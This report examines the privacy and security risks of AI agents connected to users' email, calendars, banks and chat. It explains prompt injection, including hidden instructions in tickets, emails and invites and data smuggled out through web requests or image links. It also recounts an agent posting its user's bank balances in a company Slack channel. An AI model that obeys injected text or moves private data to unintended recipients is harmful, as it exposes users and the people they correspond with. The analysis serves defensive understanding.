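# AI agents across connected apps: risks to users' control, records and freedom to switch

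## What changes when a chatbot can act in a user's accounts

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions in other systems to reach a goal its user has set. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a given text. Chatbots run on the same kind of model, but a chatbot shows the model's output to a person, who reads it and decides what to do. An agent turns part of the output into actions, such as searching a mailbox, moving an appointment or paying a deposit. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) uses email as an example. A chatbot can help with the wording of an email, while an agent can in theory read a colleague's message, write a reply and send it on its own.

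Programmers had such tools before the general public did. In September 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched one for ordinary users called Muse. People can now connect agents to their email, messages, calendars, files, shops and bank accounts, often several at once. An agent with that much access can leak data, follow the wrong person's instructions or do something its user did not want, and it may leave too little evidence to show what happened. The company that supplies the agent also gains power over the user, as does any company that decides which agents may run on a phone or work in an app. The problems of security and control are linked because a remedy for one can worsen the other. For example, a phone maker that allows only agents it has vetted will keep out some dangerous ones, but it can use the same rule to keep out competitors.

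### How an agent works

An agent runs in a loop. A program gives the model a block of text, called the context, which contains the user's request, the agent provider's standing instructions, a list of available tools and whatever the agent has read so far. (The agent provider is the company or project that supplies and runs the agent, and it may not be the company that made the model.) The model then produces either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to a service, such as "send this message to this person". The program carries out the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer, the program reaches its step limit or the agent needs the user's permission to continue.

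In most current agents, the model proposes each step, and the surrounding program executes or blocks it. This division matters for safety because the program can apply fixed rules to a proposed step whatever the model has written. *AI Agents and Memory*, a policy brief from the American think tank New America, calls this program the orchestrator but assigns the planning to it rather than to the model. Mistakes can also carry forward as the agent loops through a task. In New America's example, a tool that misreads a time zone can disrupt every later step.

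To reach a mailbox or a calendar the agent needs a connector, the link through which it reads from or acts in one outside service. Most large services handle permission for this through a standard called OAuth, which works as follows:

1. The user chooses "connect" in the agent, and the agent sends the user to the mail service's own sign-in page. The password goes to the mail service and the agent never receives it.
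2. The mail service lists what the agent is asking for, for example to read mail, or to read and send it. This extent is the scope.
3. If the user agrees, the service issues a token, a credential that the agent presents with each later request in place of the password.

Access tokens often expire within hours, but many services also issue a longer-lived token that lets the agent obtain new ones without asking the user again. A single approval can therefore last for months, until the user withdraws it or the service ends it. On each request, the mail service checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the action, but it cannot check whether the user wanted that message sent to that person.

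Developers once had to write a separate connector for every pairing of an agent with a service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024, removes much of that work. A service runs an MCP server, which offers a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. Any compatible agent can read the list and use the tools. Google runs a public MCP server for its Maps service that looks up places and calculates travel times. New America compares MCP to USB-C, the plug that fits many devices. MCP standardizes the form of a request, but OAuth or some other check on the server determines whether the agent may make it.

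Many shops, clinics and town halls offer no connector. An agent can still use their websites through screen automation, which means operating the visible interface as a person would. The program captures the page, the model picks a button to press or a field to fill, and the program carries out that action and captures the page again. A connector's grant can allow reading and forbid sending, but a browser signed in to a website can usually do everything there that the user can. Any narrower limit has to come from the agent's own software.

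Memory and the ability to run in the background also separate an agent from a simple script. Memory is information about the user that the agent keeps from one session to use in later ones. New America describes an agent that books a doctor's appointment using the user's preference for mornings, usual means of transport and insurance details, each from a different app. Running in the background means that the agent can start work on a schedule or when something happens, such as the arrival of a reply.

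### Dinner with Ana on Friday

Suppose a user asks a chatbot with no connected accounts to "arrange dinner with Ana on Friday". The chatbot can only return text. It might draft a message, "Hi Ana, are you free for dinner on Friday, around half past seven?", suggest a few kinds of restaurant and advise booking early. It has no information about which Ana this is or whether the user is free on Friday. If the draft is clumsy, the user can delete it before Ana sees it.

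An agent with access to the user's messages, calendar, a booking site and a payment card could make the following calls.

| Call | Service and action | Result | Change outside the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Messages: find the latest conversation with Ana | Ana is free after seven and has a nut allergy | None |
| 2 | Calendar: read Friday evening | Free from 18:30 | None |
| 3 | Booking site: search for a table for two | Two restaurants have one at 19:30 | None |
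| 4 | Messages: propose the first restaurant to Ana | Ana accepts two hours later | Ana has a message in the user's name |
| 5 | Booking site: reserve there, giving the user's name and number and Ana's allergy | Failure: the table has gone | The first restaurant has the details |
| 6 | Booking site: reserve at the second restaurant | Table held for a deposit | The second restaurant has the details and holds a table |
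| 7 | Payment card: pay the deposit | Paid | Money has left the account |
| 8 | Messages: tell Ana about the new place | Delivered | Ana has a second message |
| 9 | Calendar: add the dinner | Entry created | The user's calendar has changed |

The first three calls only read data, but they copy Ana's words from the messaging app into the agent's context, which usually means onto the servers that run the model. The other six make changes, some of which are harder to undo than others. The user can delete a calendar entry in seconds, but may not get a deposit back and can't take back a message once Ana has read it.

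Call 5 is based on a case in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026). There, an agent gives the user's address to a restaurant, the reservation fails, and the agent tries another restaurant that the user might have preferred anyway. The first restaurant still has the address. Someone who phones a restaurant and learns that it is full will often hang up before giving any details.

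Many agents guard against unwanted steps with an approval prompt, a request that the user confirm an action before the agent takes it. A rule requiring approval for messages and purchases would stop this agent at calls 4, 7 and 8. It would not stop call 5, because a reservation is neither a message nor a purchase. That call failed to book a table but still gave the restaurant Ana's medical information.

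### Which risks are new

AI agents have the same serious problems as the chatbots whose models they use. Chatbots state false things fluently, and they can flatter users and agree with their mistakes. Their makers cannot fully explain why a model gives one answer over another. People type secrets into chatbots, and the company that runs the chatbot may store what they type. Some chatbots keep a memory, and those that summarise web pages can read hostile instructions in a page.

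The July 2026 study by Jenkins and colleagues is the broadest statement from specialists on what changes when a chatbot can act as an agent. Thirty experts from universities, industry and government met in Valencia from 11 to 13 March 2026. Working in three groups, they imagined future uses of agents and the problems these might cause, asked what makes those problems hard to fix, and proposed research and policy. The results fall under four themes: who is responsible, what users can authorise, whom the agent serves, and what happens when things break. The study is a good guide to what informed people worry about, but it doesn't count incidents or estimate how likely any harm is. The lead researcher opened the workshop with an overview of recent developments that used one product, OpenClaw, as its illustration, which may have influenced the scenarios.

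The most basic change is that the chatbot can directly affect things outside the conversation. When a chatbot only answers questions, a wrong answer has no effect until a person believes it and acts on it, which gives that person a chance to catch the error, though not reliably. In the dinner case, that check is missing wherever the agent acts without asking. The stakes can also be higher. New America imagines an agent that files an outdated medical record with a public office, causing its user to lose a disability benefit with no explanation of what went wrong.

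An agent also combines information from accounts that used to be separate. The booking site has a record of the table and the bank has a record of the deposit, while the agent has both, plus Ana's allergy and the user's whereabouts on Friday night. Facts that are harmless separately can become sensitive when combined. In an example from Jenkins and colleagues, a pet-care assistant schedules deliveries, and its activity reveals when a home is empty, which is useful to a burglar or a fraudster. They add that an agent's actions can reveal information even when it transmits nothing sensitive. For instance, the fact that an agent often reads messages aloud could be used to guess at its user's eyesight.

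Ana's answer arrived two hours after the question, and the user may have been asleep or in a meeting when calls 5 to 9 ran. Privacy law and software design mostly treat consent as a single event, in which a person agrees to a stated use and that use takes place. Jenkins and colleagues argue that this approach fails when one instruction sets off a chain of steps with retries. If the user changes their mind halfway, another company's agent further down the chain may carry on, and whoever has already received the data still has it. Asking for consent at every step would not solve this, and the researchers point to cookie banners, which taught people to click without reading. They suggest that agents learn what their users want and ask only when they depart from the expected path, with real authentication or fixed barriers in the code for the most sensitive decisions. They leave open where the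 threshold for asking should be, and one setting seems unlikely to suit everyone.

Other people can also influence the agent. It reads Ana's message and the text of every restaurant listing in the same context as the user's request, so anyone who can email the user or write a listing can add text to that context. Prompt injection is text placed in such material that the agent treats as an instruction. Meta lists the theft of private data and forced actions among its possible results. A chatbot that reads web pages has the same weakness, but it has access to far less data worth stealing and has little power to act. Influence can also be legal. Jenkins and colleagues include advertisers, platform operators and tool providers, who can shape what an agent does through contracts, default settings and commercial incentives.

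Ana agreed to none of this. An agent read her messages, stored a medical fact about her and passed it to two restaurants because someone else clicked to allow it. The case is plausible, since Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises that Muse will remember the dietary restrictions of a user's friends before it sends out invitations. People have always passed on such facts about each other, and most guests would be glad of it. But now a company's system keeps the fact and can use it again for another purpose.

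The experts disagreed about how to judge such cases. Many privacy researchers rely on contextual integrity, a theory that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which someone first shared it. By that test, telling a restaurant about an allergy seems appropriate, but telling an insurer does not. But an agent works in many settings at once, and some participants argued that the theory should be abandoned because no settled norms exist yet for what an agent does. Others thought the theory was sound and needed only new methods for applying it. The dinner case supports the second group, because the norms around allergies and restaurants are clear enough and the difficulty is in getting software to follow them.

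Jenkins and colleagues observe that a user can at least see a chatbot's single output, but may have little view of an agent's intermediate decisions, the data it opened or the alternatives it passed over. The final message "Dinner is booked for 19:30" is accurate but omits the first restaurant. Responsibility is also spread out, because the model, the program around it, the connector and the booking site may belong to four different organisations, each with part of the evidence. The study therefore sets strict conditions for real human oversight: the person in charge needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure for putting things right. A user with a phone and an approval prompt has the authority, but the other conditions depend on what the agent provider has built.

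### The main designs in late 2026

Consumer agents run in different places, and the location largely determines who holds the tokens and memory and who could read the context.

Muse runs on Meta's machines. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026 for people aged 18 and over. (Meta also uses the name for its models, such as Muse Spark, which powered the agent at launch.) Users write to it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and they can give it a name and an avatar (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). This has some bearing on risk, since Jenkins and colleagues link people's willingness to share personal information to the human qualities they see in an AI system. A basic version is free, and subscriptions cost $20 or $100 a month.

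Meta says each user's Muse agent runs on a separate virtual machine, a walled-off computer in the cloud that also holds the user's data and the credentials for connected services. The machine has its own browser, so Muse can fill in forms on sites that have no connector, and Muse keeps working after the user closes the app. A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine behind a system-level barrier and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Users choose which apps to connect and, for email, whether Muse may only read or may also send. Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. It can use stored passwords without seeing them, and it can pay with a one-time card number so that the shop doesn't see the real one. An audit trail lists Muse's past and planned actions for the user.

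On paper, this is a careful design that addresses several of the worries above. The separate machines keep one user's agent away from another's, and Sentinel, which runs outside the model that proposes actions, can refuse bad proposals. Neither protects the user from Meta. Meta promises to keep conversations and the data on the virtual machine away from its advertising systems, and lets users opt out of having their interactions train its models. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, points out that the advertising promise is a policy, which a company can change, and not a property of the system. Meta has announced a version for later in 2026 that would provide a technical guarantee, because only the user would hold the key that decrypts the machine.

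Muse spread quickly. It reached Canada on 18 September (Blake, 2026, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*) and the United Kingdom by 24 November. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026), dated 7 December, announced its arrival in the European Union. On 21 October Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told financial analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). The risks depend far more on how many people still use Muse and how many have connected a mailbox or a card, which that figure does not measure.

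Google and Microsoft build their agents into products that people already use. Google's Gemini works inside Gmail, Calendar and Docs and is the assistant on Android phones. Microsoft Copilot works inside Outlook, Word and Teams. *Meta's AI agent Muse launches in the UK* (Clifton, 2026) calls Muse the first agent product from a Big Tech company in the UK, which is true only if Gemini and Copilot count as features of older products. That label matters little for risk. The company that supplies a built-in agent already stores the user's mail and documents, so the user doesn't need to give an access token to another company. In a workplace, the employer's administrator may decide what the agent can access, regardless of what the employee prefers. The maker of a phone's operating system can also give its own agent access that it withholds from others, which is why regulators have become involved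 in Android's access rules.

OpenClaw, by contrast, is an open-source program that users install on their own computer or a rented server and talk to through ordinary messaging apps. They choose which company's model it runs on and what to connect. Its memory is stored in files on their machine, which makes it easier to move elsewhere, but the tokens and passwords are stored there too, and users have to protect them. No provider sets limits on the agent or stops it when something goes wrong. Unless the model also runs on the user's machine, the context is still sent to the model's maker with every turn of the loop. OpenClaw was popular with developers and programmers by September 2026, but agents of its kind had not yet caught on widely, according to Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026). Jenkins and colleagues think that keeping sensitive data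 under local control could limit the damage from unsafe actions, though they do not expect it to replace consent. Ana's messages would stay on a friend's laptop instead of a company's server, but an agent would still have read them without Ana's agreement.

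## How permissions combine when one agent holds many accounts

The agent needed one conversation, one evening of a calendar, one table and one payment to book dinner with Ana, but the user had connected four whole accounts. The company that holds the data writes the consent screen for each connection and describes only its own service, so no screen describes what the agent can do with all the accounts together.

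### What a single grant allows

Suppose a user wants an agent to find an airline's confirmation email in Gmail and put the flight in Google Calendar. Google's consent screen shows the agent's name and a short list of permissions. The flight times are in the body of the email, and the usual scope for reading message bodies covers the whole mailbox. The usual scope for adding a calendar event also lets the agent change and delete existing events. Once the user approves and the agent receives its tokens, it searches for the airline's name, opens one message and creates one event.

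Permission to read a mailbox continues after the task it was granted for is finished. It covers every message since the user opened the account and every new one until someone withdraws the permission. Some of those messages contain password-reset links for other services, so the agent can use them to get into accounts the user never connected. An OAuth scope typically specifies a kind of data and a kind of action. It can seldom limit the agent to reading this week's message from an airline to update a calendar, and it can't control where the agent sends the text afterwards.

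Some connectors allow many different actions with a single approval. *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*, an audit by the security company PromptArmor, reports that an email connector can send, forward, archive and delete messages. A calendar connector can answer invitations on the user's behalf and change events on shared calendars.

Connecting an app is also very easy. *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity* (McAteer, 2026) describes how users add one to Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's AI company. They search a catalogue, click on the app and sign in through the browser, and the agent is ready. McAteer considers this ease the product's main novelty, and for most users it is an improvement on pasting credentials into a settings file. But none of these steps concerns the apps the user has already connected.

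### Counting the flows between accounts

When an agent can read one account and write to another, it can carry information from the first to the second. The number of such flows is easy to calculate. If the agent can read *r* accounts and write to *w* accounts, there are *r* × *w* pairs. In some of those pairs an account is matched with itself, once for each of the *b* accounts that the agent can both read and write to. Removing them gives:

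flows = *r* × *w* − *b*

An agent might be connected to email, messages, a calendar, files, a shop and a bank, with permission to read all six and write to all except the bank. It could then move data from one app to another along 25 routes (6 sources × 5 destinations, minus the 5 pairs in which both are the same app). For example, it could put a bank balance into an email, or the title of a medical appointment into a delivery note for the shop. None of these routes appears on any of the six consent screens, because each service lacks information about the agent's other accounts.

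If the user connects a workplace chat that the agent can both read and write to, the total rises to 7 × 6 − 6 = 36. The agent can copy information into the chat from the six existing accounts, and from the chat into the five that accept writing, so this one connection adds eleven flows.

The formula counts possible flows, most of which will never cause harm. One of the 25, copying a flight from email to a calendar, is the reason the user connected the accounts. In other respects the count is too low. It leaves out leaks within one account, such as quoting one client's email in a reply to another, and it counts email as a single destination although an email can reach anyone with an address. It also leaves out the agent's own tools. PromptArmor points out that many AI applications can search and browse the web before the user connects anything, and every page request sends some information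 to whoever runs the site. Counting the web as one more place the agent can write to raises the first total from 25 to 31.

A single flow of data between two connected apps can be enough to cause a leak. PromptArmor gives the example of a company that connects an agent to Confluence, where it keeps internal articles, and to Zendesk, where it answers customers. The agent can only read Confluence, so it can't send articles out through that connector, and Zendesk alone contains no internal articles. With both connected, a customer could hide instructions to the agent in a support ticket and receive a confidential article in the reply. An administrator who approved each connector separately could easily miss this risk.

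### Bank balances in a company Slack channel

An AI agent exposed the personal finances of Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, without any outsider's involvement. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) recounts the incident, which Mac made public in October 2026. The agent posted a "monthly financial audit" under Mac's name in the executives' channel of the company's Slack, a workplace messaging app. The post listed his bank balances and detailed expenses, including credit card payments and the costs of building a home gym in a barn, down to the drains for a septic tank.

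The agent was a Grok Bot. Its maker, SpaceXAI (now SpaceXSI), had only just introduced the link to bank, card and investment accounts, which Musk promoted on 26 September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot's Finance Integration Puts AI Inside Your Bank and Brokerage* (2026). When Mac complained, the bot replied that it was at fault and would delete the post if it was still up. Such an apology is more text generated by the model, so it is poor evidence of what went wrong.

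The product's design offers a better clue to the cause of the leak. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, connects it with the agents' use of one shared cloud computer. A user can create several named bots, which Beliūnas (2026), in *The Ultimate Guide to Grok Bot*, describes as sharing a browser, a file system and a terminal for typing commands. The company also encourages users to divide work among the bots. In the launch announcement, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Grok Bot*, a "chief of staff" bot directs specialists for the inbox, expenses, recruiting and so on. Because the bots share a computer, a file that one saves or a site where it has signed in may be open to the others, even though a user could reasonably assume that only the expenses bot sees the bank statements.

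A bot could have made the post through an ordinary mistake, such as choosing the wrong channel or mistaking a personal report for a company one. The leak required only permission to read the bank account and permission to write in Slack.

A read-only link to the bank would therefore not have prevented it. In the example with six accounts, making the bank read-only reduces the total from 30 flows to 25 by removing the five that end at the bank, but the five that start there remain. The setting is well worth using because it stops the agent from moving money, but the agent can still read the balance and copy it into any app where it can write.

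Even an agent that can only read may disclose private information. PromptArmor notes that a search tool sends the search terms to another company, so an attacker who controls the site being searched can collect private information from the site's logs. A connector that only reads email may also download attachments, which can carry malware.

In August, Musk promised a user who was thinking of connecting a bank account to Grok Bot that the company would "make you whole" if the bot made a mistake, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Made a Wild Promise to User Willing to Give* (2026). Compensation might work for a payment sent to the wrong person, but it can't make colleagues forget a bank balance they have read.

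### The confused deputy

A bank or chat service that receives a request with a valid token has little reason to refuse it. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described an older version of this problem. A company ran a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can execute, for its paying customers. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there, alongside the company's billing records. Customers could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and when one of them entered the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The customer had no right to write to the billing file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

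Hardy called a program a confused deputy when it acts for more than one party and uses one party's authority to carry out another's wishes. An agent is in a similar position because it has the user's authority over every connected account, while the text that shapes its next step comes from the user, the agent provider and anyone whose message or web page it reads. According to an article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, the usual checks establish whether a credential is valid, but not which agent used which tool to do what to which resource. For example, a database account usually doesn't show whether a person, a script or a language model is using it.

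Mac's case fits only loosely, since nobody else was steering the agent. The agent had permission to read the bank account for one purpose and to write in Slack for another. It used the two together for something Mac did not want, and Slack had no way to detect this.

Hardy's solution was to send the permission with the request. A customer who names an output file also gives the compiler permission to write to it, and the compiler uses that permission instead of its own. Similarly, an agent would receive access to one file or one channel along with the task. Google Drive already has a scope that works roughly this way, covering only the files that a user opens or creates with a given program. This approach is harder to apply to mailboxes, because users often want the agent to find a message they can't identify in advance.

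### Which flows are appropriate

The confused deputy problem explains how an unwanted action passes every check, but not which flows of information are unwanted. The same technical path may serve a user well one day and embarrass them the next. In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out contextual integrity, the theory that divided the experts at the Valencia workshop, to address that question. It compares five features of a flow with the norms of the setting: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or in exchange for a service.

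In Mac's case, the bank may show Mac the account balance, and Mac may show it to an accountant in confidence. Sharing the same balance with a group of colleagues breaks the norm. If the balance belonged to the company, its executives would be a natural audience, and the report might well be titled "monthly financial audit". An agent that judged the post by its form alone could therefore misjudge whether sharing the balance is appropriate.

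An OAuth grant identifies only the sender (the bank), the first recipient (the agent) and, in broad terms, the kind of information, but not the final recipient or the terms. The theory is also hard to apply to whole accounts, because a mailbox can hold a letter from a hospital, a receipt for shoes and a friend's message about a divorce, each with its own norms, and the user gives permission for all three at once. The theory still gives a clear way to judge a proposed remedy, by how many of the five features the remedy can take into account.

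### Signal's objection

Signal, the non-profit behind the encrypted messaging app, objects to letting agents read across apps at all. At the SXSW conference in March 2025, its president, Meredith Whittaker, gave the example of an agent that finds a concert, buys the tickets and tells the user's friends. Such an agent would need access to the browser, a payment card, the calendar and the messaging app. Whittaker argued that this is close to full control of the device, and that the data would almost certainly go to a cloud server because capable models are too large to run on a phone. In her view, security depends on keeping apps and the operating system separate, and such agents break down that separation.

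With end-to-end encryption, only the devices of the people in a conversation have the keys to read it. Signal's servers, for example, pass on messages that Signal can't decipher. An agent reads a message after the phone has decrypted it, through a connector, a notification or the visible screen, and then usually sends a copy to the servers that run the model. The encryption protects the original message in transit but not this copy, which the agent provider may store, a hacker may steal from the provider, and a court may order the provider to hand over.

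Ana bears much of this risk. Ana may have chosen an encrypted app and set the messages to disappear after a day, but the agent's memory can keep a record of the allergy for years. Nothing in the app shows Ana that an agent can read the messages.

Signal acted on a related concern in May 2025, when it changed its Windows app to block screenshots by Microsoft's Recall feature by default. Recall regularly saves pictures of the screen so that users can search their past activity. Signal blocked them with a mechanism meant for copyrighted video. It acknowledged that this could interfere with screen readers and other accessibility tools, and complained that Microsoft had given app makers no better option.

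Companies that build agents and similar features have addressed such concerns mostly with technical safeguards, though not always in response to Signal. Microsoft made Recall optional and stores its screenshots encrypted on the user's computer. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing run models on servers designed to stop even the operator from reading the data, and both companies let outside researchers examine parts of the system. Meta has also promised a version of Muse in which only the user would hold the decryption key.

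If these systems work as described, they answer the part of the objection that concerns the agent provider's access. They do much less to control data moving between apps. An agent on a perfectly sealed server could still post a bank balance in Slack, since posting is one of its permitted actions. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about systems that keep an agent's memory private, which protect the data while the model is working but not when the agent uses a tool that affects the outside world. Ana still hasn't consented, either. Signal is right about what encryption stops protecting, but the argument is weaker against an agent with much narrower access than the one in Whittaker's example.

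### Narrower grants and separate agents

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed least privilege among the basic principles of computer security. Under this principle, every program should have only the access its job requires. The flow count roughly shows how much applying it could achieve for the agent with six accounts.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Flows |
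|---|---|---|
| One agent, six accounts, bank read-only | 6 × 5 − 5 | 25 |
| The same agent without the bank | 5 × 5 − 5 | 20 |
| All six readable, writing only to messages and calendar | 6 × 2 − 2 | 10 |
| Three isolated agents with two accounts each | 2 + 2 + 1 | 5 |
| Email and calendar only, for one task | 2 × 2 − 2 | 2 |

Removing write access makes a large difference, and some products already allow it. PromptArmor lists the controls that workplace administrators have. In Anthropic's Claude, they can set each tool within a connector to run freely, need approval or stay blocked. In OpenAI's ChatGPT, they can restrict a connected app to reading and choose whether actions added to the app later are on or off. The second ChatGPT control matters because a connector can gain new actions long after someone approved it.

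Software could also choose the scopes. Stanley and colleagues describe MiniScope, a system that works out the smallest set of OAuth scopes for a task and asks the user to approve them temporarily or permanently. But MiniScope can only choose from the scopes that services offer, and the narrowest one may still cover an entire mailbox. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, can describe a permission in much more detail, such as one payment of a stated amount to a stated person. So far, it is used mainly in banking.

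Grants that expire with the task limit how long an agent can combine permissions from different accounts. The grant itself has to expire, not just the access token. But an agent that checks for messages overnight needs lasting access, and a user who must reconnect six accounts every morning will soon look for a way to make the permission permanent. Ending a grant also does not erase information that the agent has already copied into its memory.

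Dividing the accounts among several agents avoids some of these problems. The five flows in the table assume that one agent has the bank and the shop, while two others have two accounts each. More importantly, they assume that the agents are isolated from each other. If the agents share files, a browser or a memory, or if a "chief of staff" agent can ask each of them for information, the 25 flows become possible again. Mac's bots appear to have been separate in name only, since they shared a computer.

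SpaceXSI has since put more emphasis on bots with defined roles. *Building an accounting team with Grok Bot* (Bains, Smerdon and Jenks, 2026) describes five bots in the company's own accounts department, each with a limited job such as checking contracts or issuing invoices. A job description limits an agent only if its credentials have the same limits. According to SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026), a team's shared bot can use connections made by each person or set up for the whole team. The bot keeps a separate memory for each person, but with a team-wide connection, everyone who can talk to it may be able to use the same account.

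Giving each agent its own identity also helps. The shared bots have their own names in Slack, and PYMNTS's *Dorsey's Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026) describes Buzz, a workspace from the payments company Block that records every agent's actions under that agent's identity. But companies often run agents through general-purpose accounts with broad permissions, security specialists told CFOtech Australia after an agent at Meta exposed internal data to the wrong employees. Meta said that the data had not left the company. If Mac's agent had posted under its own name, readers would still have seen the balance, but they would have known where the report came from, and Mac could have revoked only that agent's access.

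### GAAP: following each item of data

All these measures restrict which accounts an agent can reach. Stanley and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Google instead restrict where each piece of information can go. Their system, Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy (GAAP), sits between the agent and the connected services. It is designed to keep private data safe even if the model makes mistakes or an attacker controls everything the model writes.

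The model never calls a service directly. It writes a plan in a small programming language, as a numbered list of tool calls and "if" statements, and GAAP runs the plan. Suppose the user asks the agent to check in for a flight:

1. The plan refers to private data by name, for example "date of birth". GAAP stores the actual date in a private database and does not show it to the model.
2. When the plan looks up the date, GAAP attaches a label to it. Data that comes from a connected service gets a label for its source, such as the path of a file.
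3. The labels spread. If the plan combines the date with other text, the result carries the label too. The same applies if the plan only uses the data to make a decision, because sending an email only when a balance is above $10,000 would reveal something about the balance.
4. Before any call to a service, GAAP works out who would receive the data and looks for a saved permission that matches each labelled item with each recipient.
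5. If there is no such permission, GAAP stops and asks the user. It can save the answer for later tasks or apply it once.

GAAP also logs every disclosure so it can recognise data that comes back. Suppose the agent gives a passport number to the airline, and the user later asks it to email the booking confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may contain the passport number. GAAP finds the earlier disclosure in its log, labels the confirmation as possibly containing the number, and asks the user about it before the agent sends the email.

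GAAP needs a short description of each tool, called an annotation, to identify recipients. The annotation for an email tool specifies that the addressee sees the message. Another might specify that a food-ordering service returns the list of dishes but never the password. Without these details, GAAP defaults to the worst case and prompts the user with questions too broad to be useful, such as whether to share all their files with everyone reachable by email.

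The researchers tested GAAP on 20 tasks with 48 tools, using seven kinds of prompt injection. None of the attacks got private data past GAAP. All seven succeeded on at least some tasks against an ordinary agent, and five did so against each of two other defences: a second model that judges every tool call, and Conseca, a system in which an isolated model writes the rules. GAAP's rules rule out such leaks by design, so the test mainly confirms that the software follows them. The set of tasks was also fairly small, and the researchers assembled it themselves.

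GAAP made the agent somewhat less able to finish tasks. On the researchers' own set, it completed two fewer than the ordinary agent. It did about as well as the ordinary agent on AgentDojo, a public test with 97 tasks, but 10% worse on the 60 tasks of AgentDyn, where unexpected events are common. Some failures came from planning ahead. In one shopping task, the shop required a one-time code and a second payment attempt, but the plan had already forbidden a second attempt.

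Across the two public tests, it also took an average of 188 seconds per task instead of 28, and the cost of running the model rose from $28.25 to $80.78. Much of the extra cost comes from writing plans for situations that never arise, and the researchers expect to reduce it.

The number of questions may be a bigger obstacle. Across 100 tasks, many of them variations on one another, GAAP asked the user an average of 1.5 questions per task, compared with 0.2 for Conseca. Without saved permissions, it would have asked 3.8. Saved permissions cut the questions for one early task from 57 to seven. At the average rate, someone who gives an agent ten tasks a day would face about 15 questions and may stop reading them. The tests can't show whether this happens, because the researchers prepared most of the answers in advance and answered the rest themselves.

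In Mac's case, GAAP would have labelled the bank data, and the attempt to post it should have triggered a permission prompt naming the data and the executives' channel. But this depends on how Slack is annotated. If the annotation treats each channel as a separate recipient, permission to send the report to a private channel would not extend to the executives' channel. If it treats all of Slack as one recipient, one earlier approval would have let the post through.

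GAAP's guarantee does not cover several risks. It does not protect anything users type into their requests, so they have to write "given my age" instead of stating their age. It does not prevent harmful actions that disclose no data, such as deleting a file or booking the wrong flight. It relies on structured tool calls, so an agent that works by clicking through websites would be much harder to track. It also cannot control what an approved recipient does with the data.

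GAAP adds the feature of contextual integrity that OAuth most obviously lacks, the final recipient, and it describes the information far more precisely than OAuth does. It still doesn't represent the terms on which the information is shared. Once a user has allowed an airline to have a date of birth for check-in, GAAP will also let the agent give it to the airline for a marketing survey. When GAAP runs on the user's own machine, it treats the company that runs the model as one more recipient. Ana's messages could not reach that company without the user's permission, but GAAP has no way to request permission from Ana.

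## How outsiders can direct an agent through what it reads

Prompt injection is possible because anyone who can message the user can add text to the agent's context. If the agent follows instructions in that text, the sender is using the user's permissions without stealing a password.

### Why a model has no dependable boundary between instructions and data

A model receives its whole context, including any stranger's email, as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The agent's software can put markers around the email, and developers train models to give less weight to text from outside. But the markers are also tokens, and training only makes the model more likely to handle them correctly. Nothing in the software forces the model to treat the email as information rather than instructions.

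Databases once had a similar weakness. A website that pasted a visitor's text into a database command could let the visitor add commands, an attack called SQL injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison explains that he named prompt injection after this attack because both mix trusted and untrusted content. Programmers solved SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. This doesn't work for language models, which are useful because they can act on ordinary language wherever it appears. For example, someone who tells an agent to "sort out whatever the landlord needs" wants it to follow the landlord's email.

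Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into producing something its maker has forbidden. Jailbreaking mostly embarrasses the maker, while the user is the victim of prompt injection through an email or a web page.

Strangers can write to an agent that reads its user's inbox, because anyone can send email to it. They can also reach the agent through a calendar, since many services show an invitation, including the sender's notes, before the user accepts it. Anyone with edit access to a shared calendar can add text too, and shared documents and product reviews also contain other people's words. The agent can read all of this without the user opening it. For example, an agent that checks the inbox every morning may read a hostile email before its user wakes up.

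### Willison's three conditions for data theft

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data away.

Email alone meets all three of Willison's conditions, because the mailbox is private, strangers can write to it and the agent can send from it. An agent without permission to send email can still send data out through web searches and page requests. Loading an image in the agent's answer can do the same if the image's web address contains stolen text. A user who connects a calendar and a file store to an agent with web search has therefore met all three conditions, although none of these looks like a way to send secrets to a stranger. Checking for the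 conditions shows when an outsider could trigger a flow of data between accounts, which counting the possible flows does not.

Willison lists fourteen cases of this weakness from April 2023 to February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and an app for Anthropic's Claude. The vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by closing the route that carried the data out. That approach works less well when users choose and combine tools through MCP, because no single vendor controls the combination.

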